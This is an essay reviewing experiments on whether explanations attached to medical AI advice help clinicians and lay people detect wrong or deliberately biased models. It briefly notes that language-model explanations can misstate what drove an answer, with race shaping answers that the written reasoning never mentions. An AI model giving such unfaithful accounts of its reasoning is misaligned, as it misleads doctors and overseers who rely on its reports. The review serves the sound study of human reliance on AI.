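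When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before forming their own view, they followed the altered ratings in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heat maps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When they read the image first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases without heat maps and 17.2% with them, and inexperienced readers benefited most from the heat maps.

There are several reasons to doubt that withholding heat maps would generally lead to roughly double the over-reliance, as that result implies. The study had only six readers, and all of them saw the heat maps last, after reading the same images twice and getting used to the AI. The effect also shrinks after the researchers' statistical adjustments. Their adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 would lower over-reliance from 36.1% to about 24%, not to 17.8%.

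I would add a doubt about the maps themselves.

The researchers altered the model's ratings but probably left the maps unchanged. If so, each map still reflected the model's original rating, which was often better, and an attentive reader could notice that the map did not fit the altered rating. When a model itself makes a mistake, the map comes from the same faulty computation, so there may be no mismatch to notice.

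The kind of explanation also matters. In a 2024 experiment, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. The explanation was either boxes drawn around the suspicious area or a typical example of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's X-ray. When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of X-rays correctly with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, too close to tell apart. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong, so they seem to have been willing to accept its advice without checking it. Since every physician got advice and an explanation, the experiment can help a hospital choose between boxes and examples but not decide whether to show either.

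Annotations helped clinicians in a brain-scan study that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in October 2026. An earlier version, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), describes the design. Participants from ten countries looked for bleeding in 50 head scans three times, once with no advice, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer plus marks on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the published trial, reports that 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians took part and that the AI was right in 80% of cases.

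Accurate advice with marks raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 over reading unaided. With that increase, a reader who is right about 80% of scans unaided would be right about 88%. This result compares explained advice with no advice, and only where the advice was accurate, so it does not show what effect the marks have when the AI is wrong. Gaube and colleagues report that marks reduced under-reliance, especially on difficult scans with a bleed, and conclude that rejecting right advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice.

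That conclusion depends partly on how often the AI is right. If it gives 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects 10% of the right advice and accepts 30% of the wrong advice makes four mistakes by rejecting and three by accepting. Most of her mistakes come from rejecting right advice, even though she is much more likely to accept wrong advice. With a more accurate AI, the same rates would make that share larger still. *Calibrating Reliance*, a set of simulations with over 300 medical professionals who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, also found that ignoring the AI was the more common and more damaging mistake. The advice improved their accuracy by only two percentage points on average.

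*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared marked and unmarked advice, but all of the advice was correct, so the study could not test for over-reliance. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, report that the marks made internal and emergency physicians more accurate and had no clear effect on radiologists. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues gave ten sonographers an AI estimate of how far along a pregnancy was. Adding explanations brought no significant improvement over the estimate alone, and some sonographers did worse with them.

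Even a correct explanation can mislead. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares written and visual explanations, reports that when the AI was wrong, explanations with accurate content led people to agree with it. Suppose the software diagnoses pneumonia and points out a shadow in the right lung, but the shadow is a tumour. The doctor finds the shadow and feels that she has checked the advice, though she has confirmed only that the shadow is there.

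In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. They could catch errors about individual tumours when the explanation pointed to them, but the explanation did not let them evaluate how the system then got from the tumours to a stage.

### Trust as a substitute for accuracy

Many researchers have asked clinicians how much they trust AI advice that comes with an explanation, which is easier than finding out whether that trust is warranted. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed the ten studies they could find up to March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, trust rose or fell depending on the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one included only two physicians.

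Misleading explanations can also increase trust, so the most useful study in the review is one by Naiseh and colleagues, who watched 41 practitioners use AI advice on chemotherapy. The practitioners were more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them spot wrong recommendations. The study was small, but it found the pattern that critics of explanations fear.

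An earlier study by the same team suggests how this happens. Some participants skipped the explanations because they were long, slowed things down or seemed redundant. Others misread them, or used them to confirm what they already thought. Babic and colleagues predicted that explanations would be used as confirmation, but researchers who measured something similar found only a weak relationship. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who agreed with the AI's diagnosis trusted it slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own (a correlation of 0.087, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

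### Whether outcomes put doctors right

In two experiments with 223 physicians, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors who follow an AI's bad advice stop trusting it after seeing enough of their patients fail to recover. They did not vary explanations, so their results concern only how well experience corrects trust in an AI.

The physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

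In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label, so the correct rating for the drug was 50 for patients with either label. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
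| Working drug: mean rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: mean rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians held on to the labels despite 60 results that contradicted them. Those who got the useless drug also came to believe that it worked, but people often make that mistake, with or without an AI, when most patients recover from the disease anyway.

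These results show how physicians could keep believing the AI's false labels. With the useless drug, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 supposedly sensitive patients and saw 16 recover. She treated about 11 of the others and saw 8 recover. The larger number of recoveries could make the drug seem to work better in the supposedly sensitive group, though the recovery rate was about the same in both. To discover that the drug did nothing, she would have had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but by following the AI she had left only about seven of the supposedly sensitive patients untreated.

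Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians, who knew nothing about the disease, may have assumed that somebody had validated the AI, in which case deferring to it was reasonable at first. That excuses their early decisions better than their final ratings. Feedback in a clinic is usually worse than in the experiment. An antidepressant takes weeks to work, patients get better or worse for other reasons, and some never come back. If a patient is no better after two months on the wrong drug, her doctor may well conclude that her depression is hard to treat.

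### What simulated cases leave out

Researchers can use vignettes to give doctors bad advice on purpose, which would be unethical with real patients. If doctors are randomly assigned to see the advice with or without an explanation, any reliable difference in their decisions is due to the explanation. It is harder to know how large that difference would be in a hospital.

A psychiatrist answering 17 questions online for a $20 gift card has no patient to harm and is not accountable for her answers. She might follow the software out of laziness, or ignore it because nobody will blame her. *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment on chest X-rays, notes that a web-based task also leaves out the conversations in which physicians share information and debate a case. A wrong answer in an experiment therefore does not necessarily mean an injured patient in practice. On a ward, a colleague might ask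 about the heart attack, and in intensive care, a doctor who gives too much fluid can watch the patient's response and change the dose an hour later.

Experimenters also use far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, because they need enough of them to measure their effect. The advice was wrong a third of the time in the antidepressant experiment and 30% of the time in the mammogram study. Errors this frequent give doctors reason to stay alert. If software erred only once in fifty cases, doctors might stop reading the explanations and miss the error more easily. Researchers also usually scatter the errors across cases, which leaves doctors no pattern to find, although one trial used systematically biased models.

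The choice of cases can affect a study's results more than the choice of explanation. In the 2024 chest X-ray experiment, physicians given wrong advice still diagnosed one patient correctly about half the time, but another only about one time in seven. The experiment used eight cases, so swapping one or two could change the overall result.

A hospital could get better evidence by showing all its doctors the same output but hiding the explanation from a randomly chosen half. The trial would need many patients. Suppose the software is wrong for 5% of patients, and the explanation raises the share of wrong advice that doctors follow from 30% to 40%. That is serious over-reliance, but it changes the decision for only one patient in 200, so the trial would need more than 10,000 patients to detect it reliably.

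## Whether explanations help people notice a biased model

A biased model repeats the same kind of mistake, so a clinician who could see how it reached its answers might learn to distrust it. Regulators have hoped explanations would work this way. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients, and found that heat maps did little to protect them from biased models.

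### The pneumonia trial

Each clinician saw nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood or remove enough carbon dioxide from it. They used the patient's symptoms, examination, lab results and chest X-ray to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. The first two cases came without AI, to measure unaided accuracy. In the next six, a model rated the likelihood of each disease. Three of these cases used a reasonably accurate model, and three used models that the researchers had deliberately trained to rely on something irrelevant. One of the deliberately biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

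About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw a heat map with each rating. The others saw the rating alone. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the AI changed that as follows:

| | Rating alone | Rating with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (the table's figures are rounded). That difference could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point gain would have made up for less than two-thirds of the damage from the biased models, so a hospital can't count on heat maps to protect its staff from a biased model. But the trial doesn't show that the maps did any harm either. Both estimates slightly favour them, so the trial gives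 hospitals no reason to withhold them.

The trial is more informative about whether to show clinicians the model's output at all. Without heat maps, a biased rating lowered their accuracy about four times as much as an accurate one raised it. On those figures, they would be more accurate without AI if more than about a fifth of the ratings came from biased models. With heat maps, the threshold would be about a third, though both numbers are rough.

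The Hospitalist reports that most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, meaning that the clinicians diagnosed diseases patients did not have. For example, an 85-year-old with fluid in the lungs from heart failure might get antibiotics for pneumonia because the model wrongly rated pneumonia as likely.

### Why the heat maps went unheeded

The researchers had trained the pneumonia model to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. One of its heat maps highlights the collarbones, ribs and spine, where low bone density indicates a patient's age, rather than the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered such maps obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

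One difficulty is that the map left most of the reasoning to the clinician, who had to see that the colour was in the wrong place, guess that the bones mattered because they reveal age, and conclude that the model was rating patients on their age instead of on lung disease. Jabbour made a similar point to the University of Michigan, saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A sentence such as "this rating is high because the patient is over 80" would have been much easier to interpret, but the trial did not include one.

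Clinicians may also have learned not to expect much of heat maps. If good models' maps often highlight areas outside the diseased one, as earlier work on chest X-rays found, colour over the spine is weak evidence that anything is wrong. Each clinician also saw only three cases with biased ratings, which gave them little chance to learn what a normal map looks like.

Clinicians may also miss a model's bias because they are unsure of the case themselves. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) recorded what people were thinking as they decided whether to follow an AI. In a task about predicting people's incomes, participants wrongly followed it in eight instances. In five, they admitted to having little intuition about the answer and deferred to the AI. In the other three, they found the explanation agreeable but had attended to only some of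 it. The study was not medical, and eight instances prove very little. Still, clinicians who are wrong about a quarter of the time unaided must often be similarly unsure, and a doctor who can't tell whether a hazy X-ray shows pneumonia is poorly placed to reject a model's confident prediction that it does.

Some clinicians may have ignored the maps, while others may have noticed that bones were coloured and assumed there was a good reason they didn't know about. We can't tell from diagnostic accuracy which of these happened.

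People who read scans for a living might be better at noticing a biased model. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that other clinicians might understand the maps better than the ones they tested, and in the Milan mammogram study, radiologists with heat maps followed the altered ratings about half as often. But a review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which heat maps gave specialists no clear benefit. The 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans were 82.5% accurate unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Nobody had biased that model, so the experiment shows only that a heat map may add little to the prediction for specialists.

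### Accurate detail that hides the bias

The pneumonia maps at least pointed to the problem, but many AI products present their output alongside information that is true but unrelated to how the model works, such as the size of the training set. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested how such information affects people's judgement of a grossly unfair model.

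The model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. Its only rule was to predict that every Black man would fail and everybody else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time because most people in the data passed, but predicting that everybody would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

The researchers recruited 83 lay people online and showed each one eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note naming a prestigious university as the model's source. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third group saw all of that plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates, with their real exam results. Every item was correct, but the charts covered grades, test scores and other features that the model never used, and showing the similar candidates'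 real results hid the fact that the model would have failed all the Black men among them.

People who saw all the information agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the other groups. They also trusted the model more than the group with the least information did.

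In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender when commenting on the model. Fewer did so in the other groups, which also rated the model as fairer by race (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.9). The groups did not differ reliably in how they rated its fairness by gender, its overall bias or its ethics. Three of the 83 people partly worked out the rule, but nobody worked it out fully, even among those who were suspicious.

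With fewer than 30 people in a group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, and law exams are very different from medicine. Physicians know better which facts bear on a diagnosis than most lay people know what predicts a bar exam result. The experiment also doesn't test feature attribution. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the scores that would have shown race and gender, and nearly all the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment rejected a model once they could read that it used race.

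The accuracy figure matters more for hospitals, because people who favour validation want doctors to have this kind of information. Here, a true figure of 93.7% helped make a worthless model look credible. It would have been far more useful alongside the 94.8%, or broken down by group, since the model was wrong about every Black man who passed.

### Naming the trait, or only a proxy for it

An explanation that mentions race or sex should make bias easier to spot, but it won't necessarily make people's decisions fairer. Most experiments on this question have used lay people and non-medical tasks.

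The most informative study, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), asked 350 people to judge whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The researchers had trained the AI to be biased against women. It predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women that each participant saw. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model used attendance at a women's college as a proxy for gender. Some in each group also saw a bar chart of feature attributions.

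People were more likely to recognise the model as unfair when the bars named gender, but not when they named the college. Both explanations made people's own decisions less fair, because they accepted fewer women than people who saw no explanation.

The participants' comments suggest how the proxy misled them. Without explanations, they judged colleges by what they knew, and one had never heard of Kenyon. With explanations, some followed the model and wrote that a woman from a women's college hadn't gone to a good one. A doctor who sees "three missed appointments" on a list of reasons could make the same mistake and conclude that the patient is unreliable when she has no car.

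More strangely, people who had noticed the gender bias still accepted fewer women. Many wrote that they were trying to ignore gender. But they also saw a row of bars that made the model's other reasons look well founded, and a few seem to have treated the bias itself as informative. One wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model had favoured men, and told some of them which colleges were mostly female. Among people who had the college version with explanations, this increased acceptances for women and made decisions fairer between the sexes. Yet their decisions were no fairer than those of people who had received neither the explanation nor the warning, so the warning seems to have reversed harm that the explanation had caused.

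Two features of the experiment limit what it shows. The researchers built the link between gender and repayment into their data, so people who went along with the bias were slightly more accurate. And in every condition, people using the AI made fairer decisions than the AI would have made alone.

In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) found a similar effect with race. People bidding in a simulated rental housing market treated racial groups less fairly when the AI's advice came with explanations. The unfairness was no longer significant once they went back to deciding without the AI, which suggests that the advice did not change their attitudes.

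Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, varied how fair an AI's explanations looked while keeping its recommendations the same. They asked 600 lay people whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Six of the AI's recommendations wrongly followed gender stereotypes, labelling women professors as teachers and men teachers as professors. One group saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "research", another saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "she", and a third saw no highlights.

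In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people who saw the gendered words thought the AI was less fair and overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw the job-related words. They tended to overrule it against the stereotype, for example by labelling more women as professors, whether the AI was right or wrong. This spread the errors more evenly between men and women but did not make them less frequent. When people saw the job-related words, the AI looked fair to them, they followed its stereotyped recommendations, and the gap in errors between the sexes grew.

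Two versions of the citalopram software could make the same recommendation for each patient, with one listing the patient's race among its reasons and the other listing her neighbourhood. If doctors behave like these participants, they will reject more advice, including good advice, from the first version than from the second, though neither version's advice is better for patients. But doctors may react differently. Until 2021, the standard American formula for kidney function adjusted the result for Black patients, and most doctors used it without alarm, so some might consider race a medically sound reason.

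One recent experiment seems to show that telling people about bias does make them fairer. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 lay people, who decided whether to grant parole to invented prisoners. They decided alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with the recommendation plus a chart of how biased the AI was against one ethnic group. The researchers measured the gap in each person's accuracy between Black and white prisoners. The gap was widest when people decided alone and narrowest when they had the chart.

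The number of decisions probably explains this better than the charts do. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Someone with no bias at all will still do better on one group than the other by luck, and the fewer the decisions, the larger that accidental gap. The last column below gives the average gap to expect from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, which is about how accurate the participants were:

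| | Decisions per person | Gap found (points) | Gap expected from luck (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 19 |
| AI with bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 14 |

The expected gaps shrink just as the observed ones do. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort their results, but these figures make that hard to believe. The charts also came from a random number generator, and the recommendations were balanced between the groups, so there was no real bias to correct.

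### Racially biased advice to clinicians

The best evidence on clinicians and racial bias comes from an experiment that included no explanations. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man having a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They also randomly varied whether the summary described him as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

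Some participants decided without AI. The others got advice from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest the police for Black or Muslim men. The researchers made the biased version by training an existing model, GPT-2, on just 2,000 short example sentences. Some participants got the advice as an instruction to call for police or medical help. Others got it as a description, which flagged calls for risk of violence and left other calls unflagged.

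The table gives the odds that clinicians called the police for a Black man relative to a white man, and for a Muslim man relative to one whose religion the summary did not mention. A value of 1 means equal treatment.

| Advice | Black men | Muslim men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

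Only the two figures for the biased instruction differ reliably from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean calling them for about 40% of Black men in the same situation. The non-clinicians were influenced at least as much, so there was no sign that medical experience protected the clinicians. The clinicians had shown no bias of their own, although stating a man's race outright may have put them on guard where a name or a photograph would not have.

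The disparity largely disappeared when the same biased advice appeared as a flag. In MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam attributes this to the fact that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, whereas a flag lets people interpret the situation for themselves. Readers can also check a flag for violence against the call summary, which fits Fok's theory about when AI support helps.

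The margins of error for 1.54 and 1.12 overlap a good deal, which weakens the evidence that the flag was better for race alone. The difference in how closely clinicians followed the advice is much clearer. A biased instruction to call the police multiplied the odds that they would do so by 2.82, while a biased flag had no measurable effect (0.87).

But flags also made good advice less influential. Unbiased instructions multiplied the odds by 2.74, while unbiased flags multiplied them by only 1.57. A hospital that switched from instructions to flags would probably reduce over-reliance but cause some under-reliance. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased flags because the biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, which they may have found unreasonable. If so, clinicians might have been more likely to follow a model that had the same racial disparity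 but suggested the police less often.

No known trial has shown clinicians a racially biased medical model both with and without explanations. The pneumonia trial tested models with and without heat maps, but its biases concerned traits such as old age. Adam's experiment had racial bias but no explanations, and the studies that combined explanations with bias by race or sex used lay people judging loans, rents and biographies. So nobody knows whether a list of reasons would make doctors more or less likely to follow advice that is biased against Black patients. The answer could well depend on whether the list names race itself or a proxy for it.

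Such a trial would have to be large. Adam's experiment had about 90 clinicians in the group that received biased instructions, which was barely enough to detect the disparity. Based on a rough calculation from its margins of error, a trial with eight cases per clinician would need nearly 300 clinicians per group to detect the effect of an explanation that completely removed a disparity of that size, and more than 1,000 per group if the explanation only halved it.

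## What written explanations from language models do to medical decisions

A clinician has to work out what colour over the spine on a heat map means. A written explanation is much easier to read, and a language model can write one for any medical output, right or wrong. Three experiments from 2026 tested how such explanations affect people's decisions, and their main results seem to conflict. Lay people who read an explanation followed wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw only the diagnosis. Family doctors seemed to do better without an explanation, but radiologists did better with one. Dermatologists usually kept their own answer when the AI was wrong, unless a citation seemed to support the AI. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments made different comparisons.

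### Lay people and skin cancer

For *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and the published figures, as reported in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), match those in the preprint.

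Each person judged 12 photographs, which the researchers picked so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was. One group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The table shows how much the AI changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
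|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. They seem to have made people follow the AI more without helping them judge when to follow it. The extra loss from written explanations was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035), and the four overall gains are too close together to tell apart.

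Compared with showing only the diagnosis, adding a written explanation raised people's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the explanation increases the total number of right answers if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, which is a good reason to show the explanation. But this calculation counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary trip to the doctor as equally bad, and most of people's improvement with the AI came from recognising harmless moles.

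An image model made the diagnosis, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanation. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis and told it to explain the reason for the diagnosis to a lay person. GPT-4V had no information about how the image model worked, so its explanation could match the image model's actual reasons only by luck. When the image model was wrong, GPT-4V had to give reasons for the wrong diagnosis.

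GPT-4V usually based its explanations on signs in the photograph. In one case, the image model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign, but harmless moles can be asymmetric too, and few lay people know how much asymmetry is cause for concern. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs. More often, it relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see.

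Xu and colleagues told GPT-4V to list only signs it was certain of and to add nothing else, which gave it no way to express doubt. They accept that this may have made it sound more confident. Readers also seem to have paid little attention to the quality of the explanations, which three dermatologists rated. When the AI was right, written explanations rated as poor still raised accuracy 11.7 points more than heat maps rated as poor.

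### How much the physicians resisted

The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: looking at photographs of rashes and other skin conditions and typing in up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's diagnosis alone raised that by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing a diagnosis with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The 8.1-point difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better.

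Wrong diagnoses from the AI hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead researcher's department, describes the physicians' expertise as a firewall. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

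The accuracy figures don't show how often physicians followed wrong advice, because a physician who was already wrong can follow it without becoming less accurate. Suppose a physician mistakes a Lyme disease rash for ringworm, then changes her answer to eczema because the AI wrongly suggests it. She has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy stays the same. If physicians are right about one case in nine unaided, wrong advice can lower their accuracy by only about 11 percentage points, even if every one of them follows it. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could drop much more.

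The physicians' more obvious problem was that they relied too little on the AI. It was right in roughly 79% of their cases, but with its help their first answer was right only about a third of the time, far less often than if they had copied its diagnosis. Their three answers together included the right one about 60% of the time, so many of them must have listed the AI's diagnosis without putting it first.

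The written explanations did have one benefit for physicians. With them, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.08). This could matter even if diagnoses are no better, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can order a biopsy or refer the patient.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

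The most favourable result for written explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, also from 2026. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked for a diagnosis in the radiologist's own words. One group worked alone. The other three got advice from GPT-4 in one of these forms:

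- A standard answer to the instruction to diagnose the patient.
- A list of five possible diagnoses, with a reason for or against each.
- A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists shown a model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those shown the standard answer. Only the second figure bears on whether to withhold explanations, and it is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar traits. The standard answer averaged 63 words and often included a brief reason, so the experiment mostly compared a short explanation with a long one.

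These results show no sign that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's mistakes, although Spitzer and colleagues think it did. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in 30.4% of the cases it got wrong. Among those who saw the standard answer, the figure was 25.0% when GPT-4's brief account of the case was correct and 30.6% when it was not.

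The advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from the cases GPT-4 got right. Even there, radiologists don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained errors, they gave the same diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was correct. With the standard answer, they did so 81.2% of the time when the explanation contained errors and 90.1% when it didn't. These percentages come from few cases and include radiologists who would have reached the same diagnosis unaided. Still, radiologists seem to have been persuaded by the step-by-step reasoning more than they used it to test the answer.

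GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right compared with 15 for the standard answer. If radiologists were right 90% of the time when the advice was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong, one more right answer in 20 would raise their average by three points, a good part of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. After they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard answer. But in the cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, 94% of diagnoses were right with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with the standard answer, which wasn't a significant difference. Judging from the percentages, there were only eight such cases. Scores that high also leave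 little room for improvement, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from the reasoning itself.

A cleaner experiment would have GPT-4 reason step by step for all the radiologists but show half of them only its conclusion. If the conclusion alone helped as much, a hospital could get the extra accuracy without showing doctors the reasoning. Without that comparison, the result is stronger evidence for having the model reason step by step than for showing doctors that reasoning. The written reasoning may also not describe what produced the answer, as when race influenced the models' answers but their explanations never mentioned it.

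The list of five diagnoses did worst of the three formats. One patient, blind in her right eye for years, had a mass in that eye and tumours in her liver and spine. The step-by-step output correctly named melanoma of the eye, but the list ranked metastatic carcinoma first and did not mention melanoma. When the first diagnosis on a list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases.

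That is surprising, because a list of alternatives ought to remind a doctor to keep an open mind. Ploug and Holm wanted AI advice to explain why it rejected the alternatives, and this format did. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so people stop thinking of others. However, the formats failed on different cases, and the cases the list got wrong may have been inherently more misleading.

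### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A citation should be harder to fake than a rationale, because the doctor can read the source. Chanda and colleagues tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage was enough to support the answer, then made a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

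Overall, they kept about 65% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. That average conceals a large difference between cases where at least one citation seemed to support the AI's answer and cases where none did:

| | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

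Convincing citations may not account for the whole drop in resistance from 92% to 35% in the bottom row, because the physicians, not the researchers, judged which citations were convincing, and they did so after seeing the AI's answer. A physician who was already unsure may have been more inclined both to find the passage supportive and to change her mind. Some wrong answers were probably also more plausible than others, with or without a citation.

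Everyone in the study saw citations, so it can't show what would have happened without them. Physicians might still have kept about 65% of their right answers, but without being separated into wavering and confident groups. The groups are also tiny. Chanda and colleagues put the 34.8% figure somewhere between 17% and 53%, and they acknowledge that the finding is observational.

The physicians had reason to take citations seriously. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a citation supported the AI, the AI was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. The table shows the same pattern in cases where either the AI or the physician was right, but not both. When a citation seemed supportive, the AI was right in 121 of these cases and the physician in 23. Without a supportive citation, the AI was still right more often, in 50 cases to the physician's 25.

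In all, physicians rejected correct advice 61 times and abandoned correct answers to follow wrong advice 17 times. Removing the citations might have prevented some of the 17 mistakes, but it could also have led physicians to reject correct advice more often. Which error is worse would depend on the patients, and the physicians were answering exam questions that involved no real patients.

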